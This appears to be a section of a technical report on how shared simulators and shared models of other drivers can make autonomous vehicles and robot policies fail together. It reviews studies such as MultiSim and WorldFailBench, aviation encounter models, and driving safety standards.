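A single developer can still learn something by moving a finished controller to another simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Abdessalem and Nejati (2021) did this with a pedestrian detection system and two commercial simulators, Siemens PreScan and ESI Pro-SiVIC. Their search program varied a simple scene and found situations in both simulators where the system performed dangerously, which exposed several weaknesses. But when they ran the same scenes in both, the safety violations and the movements of the cars and pedestrians differed noticeably. They recommended testing in more than one simulator.

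Two simulators can also disagree because results vary randomly between runs. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, using the same driving system with fixed learned parameters. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations changed from run to run. At one four-way junction, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes hit another car and sometimes got stuck. The simulator MetaDrive produced no such variation. If a scenario fails half the time in one simulator, two runs there will disagree half the time, so a tester needs repeated runs before attributing a disagreement to a difference between simulators.

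#### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues tested whether two general-purpose simulators together predict failures better than either does alone. They used BeamNG, which models a car as a flexible body, and Udacity, which models it as a rigid one, to predict failures on a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. The controllers were three neural networks that keep a car in its lane using camera images. Each had two versions, one trained on ordinary simulated images and one on images altered to look like photographs, for a total of six cases.

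The researchers generated 10,260 roads and grouped them by the number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest one. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates in BeamNG and Udacity and compared the product with the failure rate in the twin. In four of the six cases, the product correlated better with the twin than either simulator alone did. For the Dave-2 network with ordinary images, the product's correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In one of the other two cases, the product correlated less well than either simulator.

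Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates removes false alarms. On roads with three bends and one of the tightest curves, Dave-2 failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero. It never failed on those roads in the twin either. But multiplying would also hide a real failure that appeared in only one simulator, which is the more serious mistake when looking for blind spots. A tester would then do better to use the higher of the two rates and check the suspicious roads by other means.

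#### MultiSim

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a search method that runs every candidate road in two simulators. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators and by a similar distance. The researchers then ran each of a sample of the failures it found five times in a third simulator, and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

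The MultiSim study tested three lane-keeping systems with BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which had served as the digital twin in the earlier study. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid. The paper's introduction gives 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator, but its summary of the results swaps these figures, so the size of the improvement over each method is uncertain.

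The best pair of simulators depended on the controller. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found for Dave-2 were valid, but only about a quarter of those found for another controller, TCP, were. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% were valid for Dave-2 and 80% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that one pair differs more in how the car moves and the other in how the road looks, and that each difference exposes a different weakness.

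MultiSim gives low priority to roads on which simulators disagree, although these roads would reveal an error in a simulator. On one 70 m road with three bends, for example, the same controller stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in BeamNG and Donkey. An improved version of MultiSim uses a classifier to predict such disagreements and skip most of them. To train the classifier, the researchers reversed the search, looking for roads on which two simulators gave different results. A developer worried about false confidence could use this reversed search to choose which roads to drive in the real world.

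#### Errors that all the simulators share

A second simulator helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. If the first misses them because of a formula that both simulators use, the second will miss them too, and its results will only add unwarranted confidence.

MultiSim counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators, and no test on a real road checks that result. Udacity and Donkey are both built with the game engine Unity and treat the car as a rigid body, but a common engine doesn't guarantee similar results. In the digital siblings study, BeamNG's failure rates tracked Donkey's more closely than Udacity's did in five of the six cases.

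A bigger limitation for finding faults in counterpart models is that both studies only tested road following, with no other traffic. Switching simulators helps only if it changes the part that might be wrong. For the merging car, a developer could switch between simulators with different physics and graphics, see the 12 m merge succeed in all of them, and learn nothing about reaction time if all the followers ran on IDM.

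### More varied simulated drivers

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) by varying the traffic around it at a simulated junction without traffic lights. Policies that had learned by trial and error drove the other cars. The researchers selected a set of policies that could all complete their routes but took noticeably different paths. These cars could steer as well as change speed, so they approached the planner's car from more angles than cars that follow a fixed line. The tests produced many kinds of collision and near miss.

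Some of those collisions would have happened to any driver. To separate them from collisions caused by the planner's defects, Nishiyama and colleagues rewound each simulation from the crash by roughly a driver's reaction time. They then resumed it with different planner settings, or with a replacement policy that had learned which actions are least likely to lead to a crash. If either change prevented the collision, they classed it as avoidable.

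Rewinding a simulated crash and substituting another driving policy helps separate shared weaknesses from scenes that are simply too hard, because it tests whether the crash was preventable instead of counting how many systems crashed. Two companies' planners that both fail in avoidable scenes are more likely to share a weakness than two that both fail in unavoidable ones. The classification still depends on the simulated drivers, who react to the new manoeuvre after the rewind. If they brake sooner than people would, the method will classify some unavoidable crashes as avoidable. It also depends on the replacement policy, since a better one might have escaped a crash that this one couldn't.

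Later work made varied traffic easier to obtain, including the learned cars that Peng and colleagues added to nuPlan-R. The usefulness of such traffic still depends on how it varies. Policies all trained in the same simulator, with a reward for making progress without collisions, may take different paths but still all react instantly.

### Equal success rates and different failures

Developers often check a simulator by running several control policies both in it and in a more trusted environment, then comparing success rates. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that comparison is enough for seven learned simulators, which predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. The main reference was RoboTwin, a conventional simulator in which two-armed robots handle objects. Five policies attempted 20 tasks in RoboTwin, 50 times each, and then the same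 tasks in the learned simulators.

Human experts labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong, such as grasping an object or putting it down. The researchers then measured how well each learned simulator reproduced the differences between policies, both in overall success and in how often each policy failed at each stage. They also ran the policies a second time in RoboTwin itself to see how much the results vary by chance.

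| Environment compared with RoboTwin | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures by stage |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

DW05 is the clearest warning because it predicted fairly well which policies succeed more often but was almost no help in predicting where each one fails. The other six predicted success rates poorly too, so checking success rates alone would have given a developer reason to distrust them. Each correlation is based on only five policies, three of which are versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data.

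The errors in individual cases were large. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of attempts in RoboTwin and failed to place a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on the wrong part of the policy. Two developers who compared their policies' failures in DreamDojo could also conclude that the policies share a weakness in placing objects when the real problem is grasping.

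Zhang and colleagues also looked for the edges of blind spots by moving, rotating or resizing an object in RoboTwin until a policy's success rate fell by at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring conditions. They collected 60 such pairs. Across the seven learned simulators, 400 of the 420 predicted changes were smaller than the real one. Choosing pairs with steep drops makes underestimates more likely, because no prediction can exceed a fall from 100% to 0%, but the simulators often got the direction wrong too. In one task, a policy that adjusts a bottle succeeded every time with the bottle turned to −60° and never at −80°. Four simulators predicted that it would do better at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

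## Should developers share a simulator or use different ones?

A shared simulator makes controllers cheaper to build and easier to compare, and it may make each one safer. But it can also cause rival products to fail together. The better choice depends on how much harm a joint failure adds, and on whether developers share the whole simulator or only parts of it.

### What a common simulator offers

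Small developers gain the most from sharing a simulator. A private digital twin can take up to five years to build, so without public tools many university groups and young companies would have nowhere to train a merging policy.

A shared simulator also makes it easier to compare cars. If two companies each report a 99% success rate in their own simulators, a regulator can't tell which car is better, because changing the simulated traffic alone can move a planner's score by several points. A common test removes that uncertainty, though both scores may still misrepresent how the cars perform on real roads.

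A simulator with many users also has more people to find its faults. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023), which maintains shared models of aircraft behaviour for American aviation, reports that outside users were the first to find and fix some of the faults in its software. But users tend to find the faults that cause them problems. A simulated driver who always brakes in time doesn't cause them problems, which may be why the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) still has no reaction time by default.

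When somebody finds an error in a shared simulator, the maintainers can correct it in one place. This helps less than it would with shared software in the car, where a patch to a braking program repairs every car that installs it. Correcting a simulator doesn't change the policies already trained in it, so each developer still has to retrain its policy, test it again and send it to its cars.

### A better tool that leaves the group worse off

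Kleinberg and Raghavan make the best-known formal argument against sharing. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. Each firm then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Their theorem says that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate common ranking with two properties. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, and yet the two firms would hire better people on average if both used their own rankings. The theorem needs two conditions:

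- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on either list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking, because a careless first choice leaves better people behind.

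The proof starts with a common ranking that is only as accurate as the private ones. If your rival uses it, you are better off with your own, because hiring second from the same list gets you its second name, while your own list gives you a fresh first choice. Suppose the common ranking then improves until, when your rival uses it, you are indifferent between it and your own. At that point, you do equally well whether both firms use the common ranking or only your rival does. By the second condition, you would do better still if your rival also used a private ranking, so both firms would gain if neither used the common one. A tiny further improvement makes each firm strictly prefer the common ranking and barely changes the group's loss.

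Both conditions describe competition for the same person, and carmakers don't compete for safe merges in that way. If one company trains its cars in an excellent simulator, they don't use up the safe gaps and leave worse ones for its rivals. The theorem therefore does not show that a better shared simulator could raise the average crash rate. Its account of how a group can end up with a common tool because each member considers only its own results still applies to simulators, as the cost comparison below illustrates.

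### Which replies to the critics apply to driving

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture mainly in hiring, with shorter remarks on lending and college admissions. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields have a different structure, and they do not discuss physical control.

Their reply to the worry about exclusion assumes a fixed number of jobs, so it fails for driving. They concede something similar about film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

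Market pressure protects against monoculture much more in hiring than in driving. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when every competitor uses the same algorithm, a firm with new information can profit by finding good candidates the others overlook. In one model of this competition, letting firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings at worst halves the total quality of the people hired, and the loss is usually far smaller. A carmaker also profits from finding an error in a shared simulator, because its own cars crash less. But it gains nothing if its errors merely differ from its rivals', although the public may benefit from that difference.

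They concede that separate algorithms bring more information to a decision when each is as accurate as the common one. They tested this by simulating hiring from 1,000 candidates, where each firm saw a candidate's true quality plus some random error. Firms with separate errors hired better candidates than firms that shared one estimate. Firms hired best under an "ensemble" monoculture, in which every firm used the average of all the separate estimates.

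The driving equivalent is a shared simulator that contains many developers' models of other drivers. This part of the argument carries over, except that testers should look at the worst result instead of the average. An average is a good way to estimate a candidate's quality, but it is a bad way to judge a manoeuvre because it can hide a crash. For example, a 12 m merge that is safe with nine of ten driver models and causes a crash with the tenth has an average success rate of 90%. The tester should then find out whether real drivers behave like the tenth model.

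Hedden and Raghavan think a lack of exploration is perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, where each person took whichever had done better so far. When everyone saw the same results, an unlucky early run could make the whole group drop the better option for good. When people were split into groups that did not share results, at least some groups usually kept trying the better option. After 1,000 choices, the combined record identified the better option more often when the groups were separate, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that this holds in general over a long enough period.

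Hedden and Raghavan then argue that hiring limits the damage, because firms cannot all hire the same person and so have to try others. Nothing similar forces developers of self-driving cars to try different approaches. Suppose a shared simulator contains cars that never let anyone in, so that signalling early and waiting for a gap scores badly. Every developer may drop that approach, and then nobody gathers the road data needed to learn that it works. The objection is therefore stronger for driving than for hiring. It weakens if some developers experiment anyway, and Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little variety in what people want can provide enough exploration.

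### How much a joint failure has to cost

Suppose two developers can both use one good simulator. Each system then fails in 0.001 of situations, and both fail together in 0.0001. If they instead build separate, poorer simulators, each system fails in 0.002 of situations, but never in the same ones as the other. Let a single failure cost 1 unit, and let a joint failure cost the usual 2 units plus an extra *J*. The average cost per situation is:

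- shared simulator: 2 × 0.001 + 0.0001*J* = 0.002 + 0.0001*J*
- separate simulators: 2 × 0.002 = 0.004

Separate simulators are cheaper once 0.0001*J* exceeds 0.002, which means once a joint failure adds more than 20 times the cost of a single one. The threshold depends heavily on both failure rates:

| Failure rate with separate simulators | Threshold for *J* if the shared simulator's joint rate is 0.0001 | Threshold if it is 0.0005 | Threshold if it is 0.0009 |
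|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (as good as the shared one) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0011 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.0015 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | 80 | 16 | 8.9 |

Separate simulators rarely eliminate joint failures, because some situations are hard for every system. If half of the original joint failures remained, at a rate of 0.00005, the threshold in the example would double to 40. If all remained, separate simulators would never be worth it.

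For two cars that crash on different roads in different years, *J* is close to zero, and the developers should share the better simulator. For a system and its backup, *J* can be very large. Suppose a failure that the backup catches causes a brief stop, with a loss of 1 unit, while a failure of both causes an accident, with a loss of 10,000. The average loss per situation is then about 1 unit with a shared simulator and 0.004 with separate ones, even though each system fails twice as often with separate simulators. A company could apply both conclusions in one car by training its driving policy in the best shared simulator and building the safety filter on a different model of other drivers.

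The threshold falls as more developers join. With ten developers, there are 45 pairs of systems that might fail together. If each joint failure of a pair adds *J* to the loss, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.0045*J* with a shared simulator and 0.02 with separate ones, so separate simulators are better once *J* exceeds about 2.2.

#### Who pays for diversity

In the two-developer example, the way to avoid joint failures at the lowest total cost is for one developer to keep the good simulator while the other uses a different one. If the two systems then never fail together, the total cost is 0.003. This is lower than the cost of sharing when *J* exceeds 10, and always lower than the cost when both developers use poor simulators.

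But the developer that switches simulators has to accept twice its rival's failure rate. If the developers split the extra cost of joint failures equally, switching adds 0.001 to a developer's failure rate and reduces its share of that cost by 0.00005*J*, so it will switch voluntarily only if *J* exceeds 20. If the public bears the whole extra cost, the developer will never switch. When switching would reduce total losses but not the developer's own, each developer's sensible choice produces a worse result for everyone together, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model but for a different reason. A regulator could change this by making companies liable for joint failures or by paying for a second simulator good enough that using it wouldn't raise a developer's failure rate.

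### Aviation's shared model of other aircraft

American aviation has deliberately shared models of other aircraft for almost two decades. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* defines an encounter model as a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, including the geometry of the encounter and how each aircraft accelerates. Engineers draw many random encounters from the model and simulate each one to see whether a collision-avoidance system prevents a crash.

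Most of the models are Bayesian networks, which break a complicated probability distribution into simpler ones by recording which variables depend on which others. The laboratory estimates the probabilities from records of real flights, mainly radar tracks, and makes them depend on region, airspace class and altitude. IDM, by contrast, is a formula that a programmer can use without any data on how local people drive.

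The laboratory maintains a family of models because pilots behave differently in different settings. "Correlated" models cover encounters in which something links the two aircraft beforehand, usually an air traffic controller directing them. "Uncorrelated" models treat the two flights as independent, as when two light aircraft cross paths by accident. Another nine networks, based on more than 96,000 recorded tracks, cover balloons, gliders, airships and ultralights.

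#### From the model to the standard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been the laboratory's main sponsor for this work since 2019, and the models are used directly in developing technical standards. *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how regulators and standards bodies use such simulations extensively to estimate collision risk. RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, used sampled encounters in the safety analysis for DO-365B, its standard for drone systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. Encounter simulations also supported part of DO-396, the standard for ACAS sXu, the small-drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family. They justified a new definition of a near miss between two small drones as coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically at the same moment.

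The models have also influenced what such systems may do. Researchers at Stanford University used encounters based on them to test whether a collision-avoidance system should tell aircraft to change speed. Speed changes reduced the risk of collision but were less safe and less efficient than turning, climbing or descending. RTCA's committee then decided against speed advice in a system intended for helicopters and air taxis. If the simulated aircraft had accelerated unrealistically, that error could have affected every product built to the standard, whatever simulator its maker used.

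#### How the laboratory checks and updates the models

The uncorrelated model has gone through a normal cycle of revision. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 2.0* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) replaced the first version, which appeared in 2008. The new version also replaced a separate model of coastal flying, which the laboratory marks as deprecated. Since moving the software to an open-source project in 2019 and 2020, the laboratory has published plans covering the next 12 to 18 months, and it consulted users before writing the 2023 plan.

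The mathematics has changed much less than the data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says the Bayesian foundation has been the same since 2008, partly because standards bodies had already adopted it and wanted models that people can inspect and understand. That is a good reason to keep it in a model that helps certify safety equipment, but it also means that behaviour the framework represents badly could go uncorrected through several updates. The 2023 plan proposed supporting newer machine-learning methods alongside the old ones.

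A model's limits can also come from the people who use it. *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* (Weinert, Underhill and colleagues, 2022) models encounters near airports, and RTCA's committee supplied the scope and key assumptions. In the model, one of the two aircraft always takes off or lands in a straight line, so it cannot be used to test how a system would cope when both aircraft are turning near the runway. The committee also writes the standard, so a situation it overlooked could be missing from both the requirements and the test.

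Stroeve, a safety researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, criticises validation in this field for relying heavily on fast simulations of large sets of encounters while giving limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. The objection to IDM is similar. Simulated aircraft may follow realistic paths while simulated pilots respond too uniformly, and simulating more encounters would not reveal that.

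The aviation case is good evidence that an industry can openly share a model of other agents, with a named owner, stable funding and a record of versions. It is weaker evidence that sharing is safe, because there could be no known joint failures simply because close encounters are rare. European researchers have built a separate encounter model for their own airspace, so manufacturers have a second model to test against.

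### Ways to share without failing together

#### Train in several simulators

A policy trained in several simulators gains less from a flaw that only one of them contains. In the earlier merging example, the tight merge stopped being worthwhile once more than 1.8% of followers failed to brake in time. A developer would therefore remove the incentive by including drivers who take a second to react in only about one training episode in fifty. If the collision penalty were 1 point instead of 10, these drivers would have to appear in more than one episode in ten.

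This calculation assumes that the policy can't identify which simulator it is in. If one simulator's traffic has recognisable spacing or speeds, the policy can learn to make the tight merge in that simulator and wait in the others. The developer should check for this by giving all the simulators similar starting traffic.

The experimental support is modest. The merging study with randomized traffic supports training among varied drivers, but only in simulated tests. The MultiSim results are about finding failures, not training. Developers can also all train in the same mixture of simulators. This removes the flaws that differ between simulators but leaves every developer exposed to the flaws the simulators share, such as the same IDM traffic.

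#### Keep some simulated drivers secret

A held-out counterpart is a model of other agents that an independent tester withholds from developers and uses only for testing. Testing with it reveals policies that do well only among the drivers they trained with. Testing the self-play drivers among IDM cars exposed this weakness, although IDM is public and therefore not a held-out counterpart.

A secret test becomes less reliable the more often a developer can take it. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test by luck each time. If its developer can submit it 14 times, the chance of at least one pass is 51%. Detailed feedback weakens the test even more, because the developer learns which simulated drivers to prepare for. A tester can reduce these problems by restricting attempts, reporting only broad results and regularly replacing some of the drivers.

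A product may fail against a held-out driver model because that model is less realistic than the public one, so the tester should compare the held-out model with recordings of real drivers before rejecting the product. A single tester for the whole industry would also be a new shared dependency, as the errors in Irregular's tests showed, so it's better to have at least two testers that don't use each other's models.

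#### Correct the simulator where policies exploit it

Most learned simulators aim for the smallest average prediction error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a simulator can be right 99% of the time and wrong in the one place that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They set up a contest between a simulator and a policy:

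$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\right|$$

Here *V* is the expected total reward of policy π, in the real system *M* or in the simulator $\widehat{M}$. Training adjusts the simulator to make the difference between these two values as small as possible for the policy where it is largest.

The practical method works in rounds. A separate network, the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of where the simulator is wrong. A data-collecting policy is then rewarded for reaching those places in the real system. The developer adds the new data, retrains the simulator and repeats the process. Dann and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the total error such a policy can accumulate bounds the simulator's error in evaluating any policy.

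The experiments covered five simulated machines, from a pendulum to a running robot, with starting data that under-represented difficult events such as impacts with the ground. Compared with ordinary training on the starting data, the method cut prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so a developer who judged simulators by average accuracy would have rejected the simulator that was more accurate in the difficult regions. Part of the improvement must come from the additional data the method collects, which the ordinary simulator did not receive.

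In a second experiment, both methods had one million steps of real experience, and new policies were trained only inside the resulting simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four control tasks, while those trained in the ordinary method's simulators failed on three.

In both experiments, however, the "real" system was also a physics simulation, and no task involved another agent. On a motorway, the method would send a car into the situations where the simulator predicts other drivers least accurately, which might mean merging 12 m in front of strangers. Developers would have to collect this data on a closed track or with volunteers in a driving simulator, where people may be more alert than usual.

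One advantage of a shared simulator is that each developer's policy searches it for errors differently. If developers reported the tricks their policies found, the maintainers could correct more errors than any one company would discover. A company might hesitate to report these tricks, though, because doing so would help its rivals and reveal something about its own training.

#### Limit joint errors during learning

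Cohen and colleagues ask whether several developers who share one dataset can still train accurate models that rarely all make the same mistake. They distinguish errors that depend on random choices during training, such as a network's starting values, from errors caused by an unrepresentative dataset. Rerunning the training may avoid the first kind, but every rerun repeats the second.

For the first kind, they prove that reruns help if the training method is stable. Stable here means that if the random choices stay fixed and the dataset changes, the answer for a given case changes with probability of at most ρ. If a single model errs on the case with probability *q*, then *k* reruns on the same data all err with probability of at most

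$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With *q* = 5% and ρ = 1%, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. The cost is high, because the data needed for such stability grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, and 1/ρ² is 10,000 here. Cohen and colleagues conclude that giving each model its own data is usually more practical.

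They prove that no training method can be relied on to help with errors caused by missing data. If a manoeuvre appears in one recording out of a thousand, as in the earlier example, developers need about 4,600 random recordings for a 99% chance of including it at least once, and about 6,900 for a 99.9% chance, whichever training method they use.

This bears on whether developers should pool their recordings. Suppose two companies have 2,000 recordings between them and can either both use all of them or take 1,000 each:

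| | Both companies lack an example | Exactly one company lacks an example |
|---|---|---|
| Both use all 2,000 recordings | 13.5% | Never |
| Each uses its own 1,000 | 13.5% | 46.5% |

Dividing the data between companies leaves a gap they all share just as likely and adds gaps that affect only one company. Developers should therefore pool their data on rare events and record more. Cohen and colleagues cite a result in which splitting a dataset between two models makes joint errors rarer than using one model twice, but it assumes that the method can learn a perfect rule, and splitting helps with errors that depend on which rule training happens to select.

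These results all concern models that sort cases into two classes. A driving policy makes a long series of connected decisions, so the same formulas may not apply to it.

#### Tell every user about an error

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, uses the 2026 incidents to propose three terms for contracts with companies that test AI systems. The tester would keep a dated record of the exact configuration behind every run. If it found a serious fault in something a customer's runs relied on, it would notify that customer, even if it found the fault during another customer's test. On request, it would check which of the customer's past runs were affected. The commentary gives no data on how well such terms work, but they would address a gap, because a normal contract requires notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test.

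The same terms would suit driving simulators if the record covered the simulator's version, the driver model and its parameter values, and the recordings. A maintainer who discovered that simulated drivers react instantly could then contact everyone who had used them. Developers would also need to record which products contain policies trained with that version, so that they could tell which cars a warning concerned.

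### What the standards ask for

IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the minimum set of reasonably foreseeable behaviours by other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account, such as how hard another vehicle might brake or how long its driver might take to respond. It does not set values for these behaviours, so two companies can both comply while assuming different reaction times, but neither may leave reaction time out, as the basic IDM formula does. The standard covers the models that define safe driving, so it doesn't tell developers which simulator to use.

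UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, goes further on both points. A manufacturer may use simulation to support its safety case, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage, but must show that the simulation is valid for those scenarios by comparing its results with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the required track tests. The regulation also uses a competent human driver as a benchmark for which collisions a system should avoid.

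That benchmark is a counterpart model shared by law, and it can have the same drawbacks as any other shared model. Reference drivers based on the regulation already differ in their assumed timing and braking, and those differences can decide the outcome of a merge as tight as 12 m. If an approval test used one fixed driver, every company would have reason to tune its system to that driver's limits. A test that drew reaction times and braking rates from a measured range of real drivers would set the same minimum for every company without giving them a single driver to tune for. Neither document requires companies to disclose whether they trained or tested with the same simulated drivers as their competitors.
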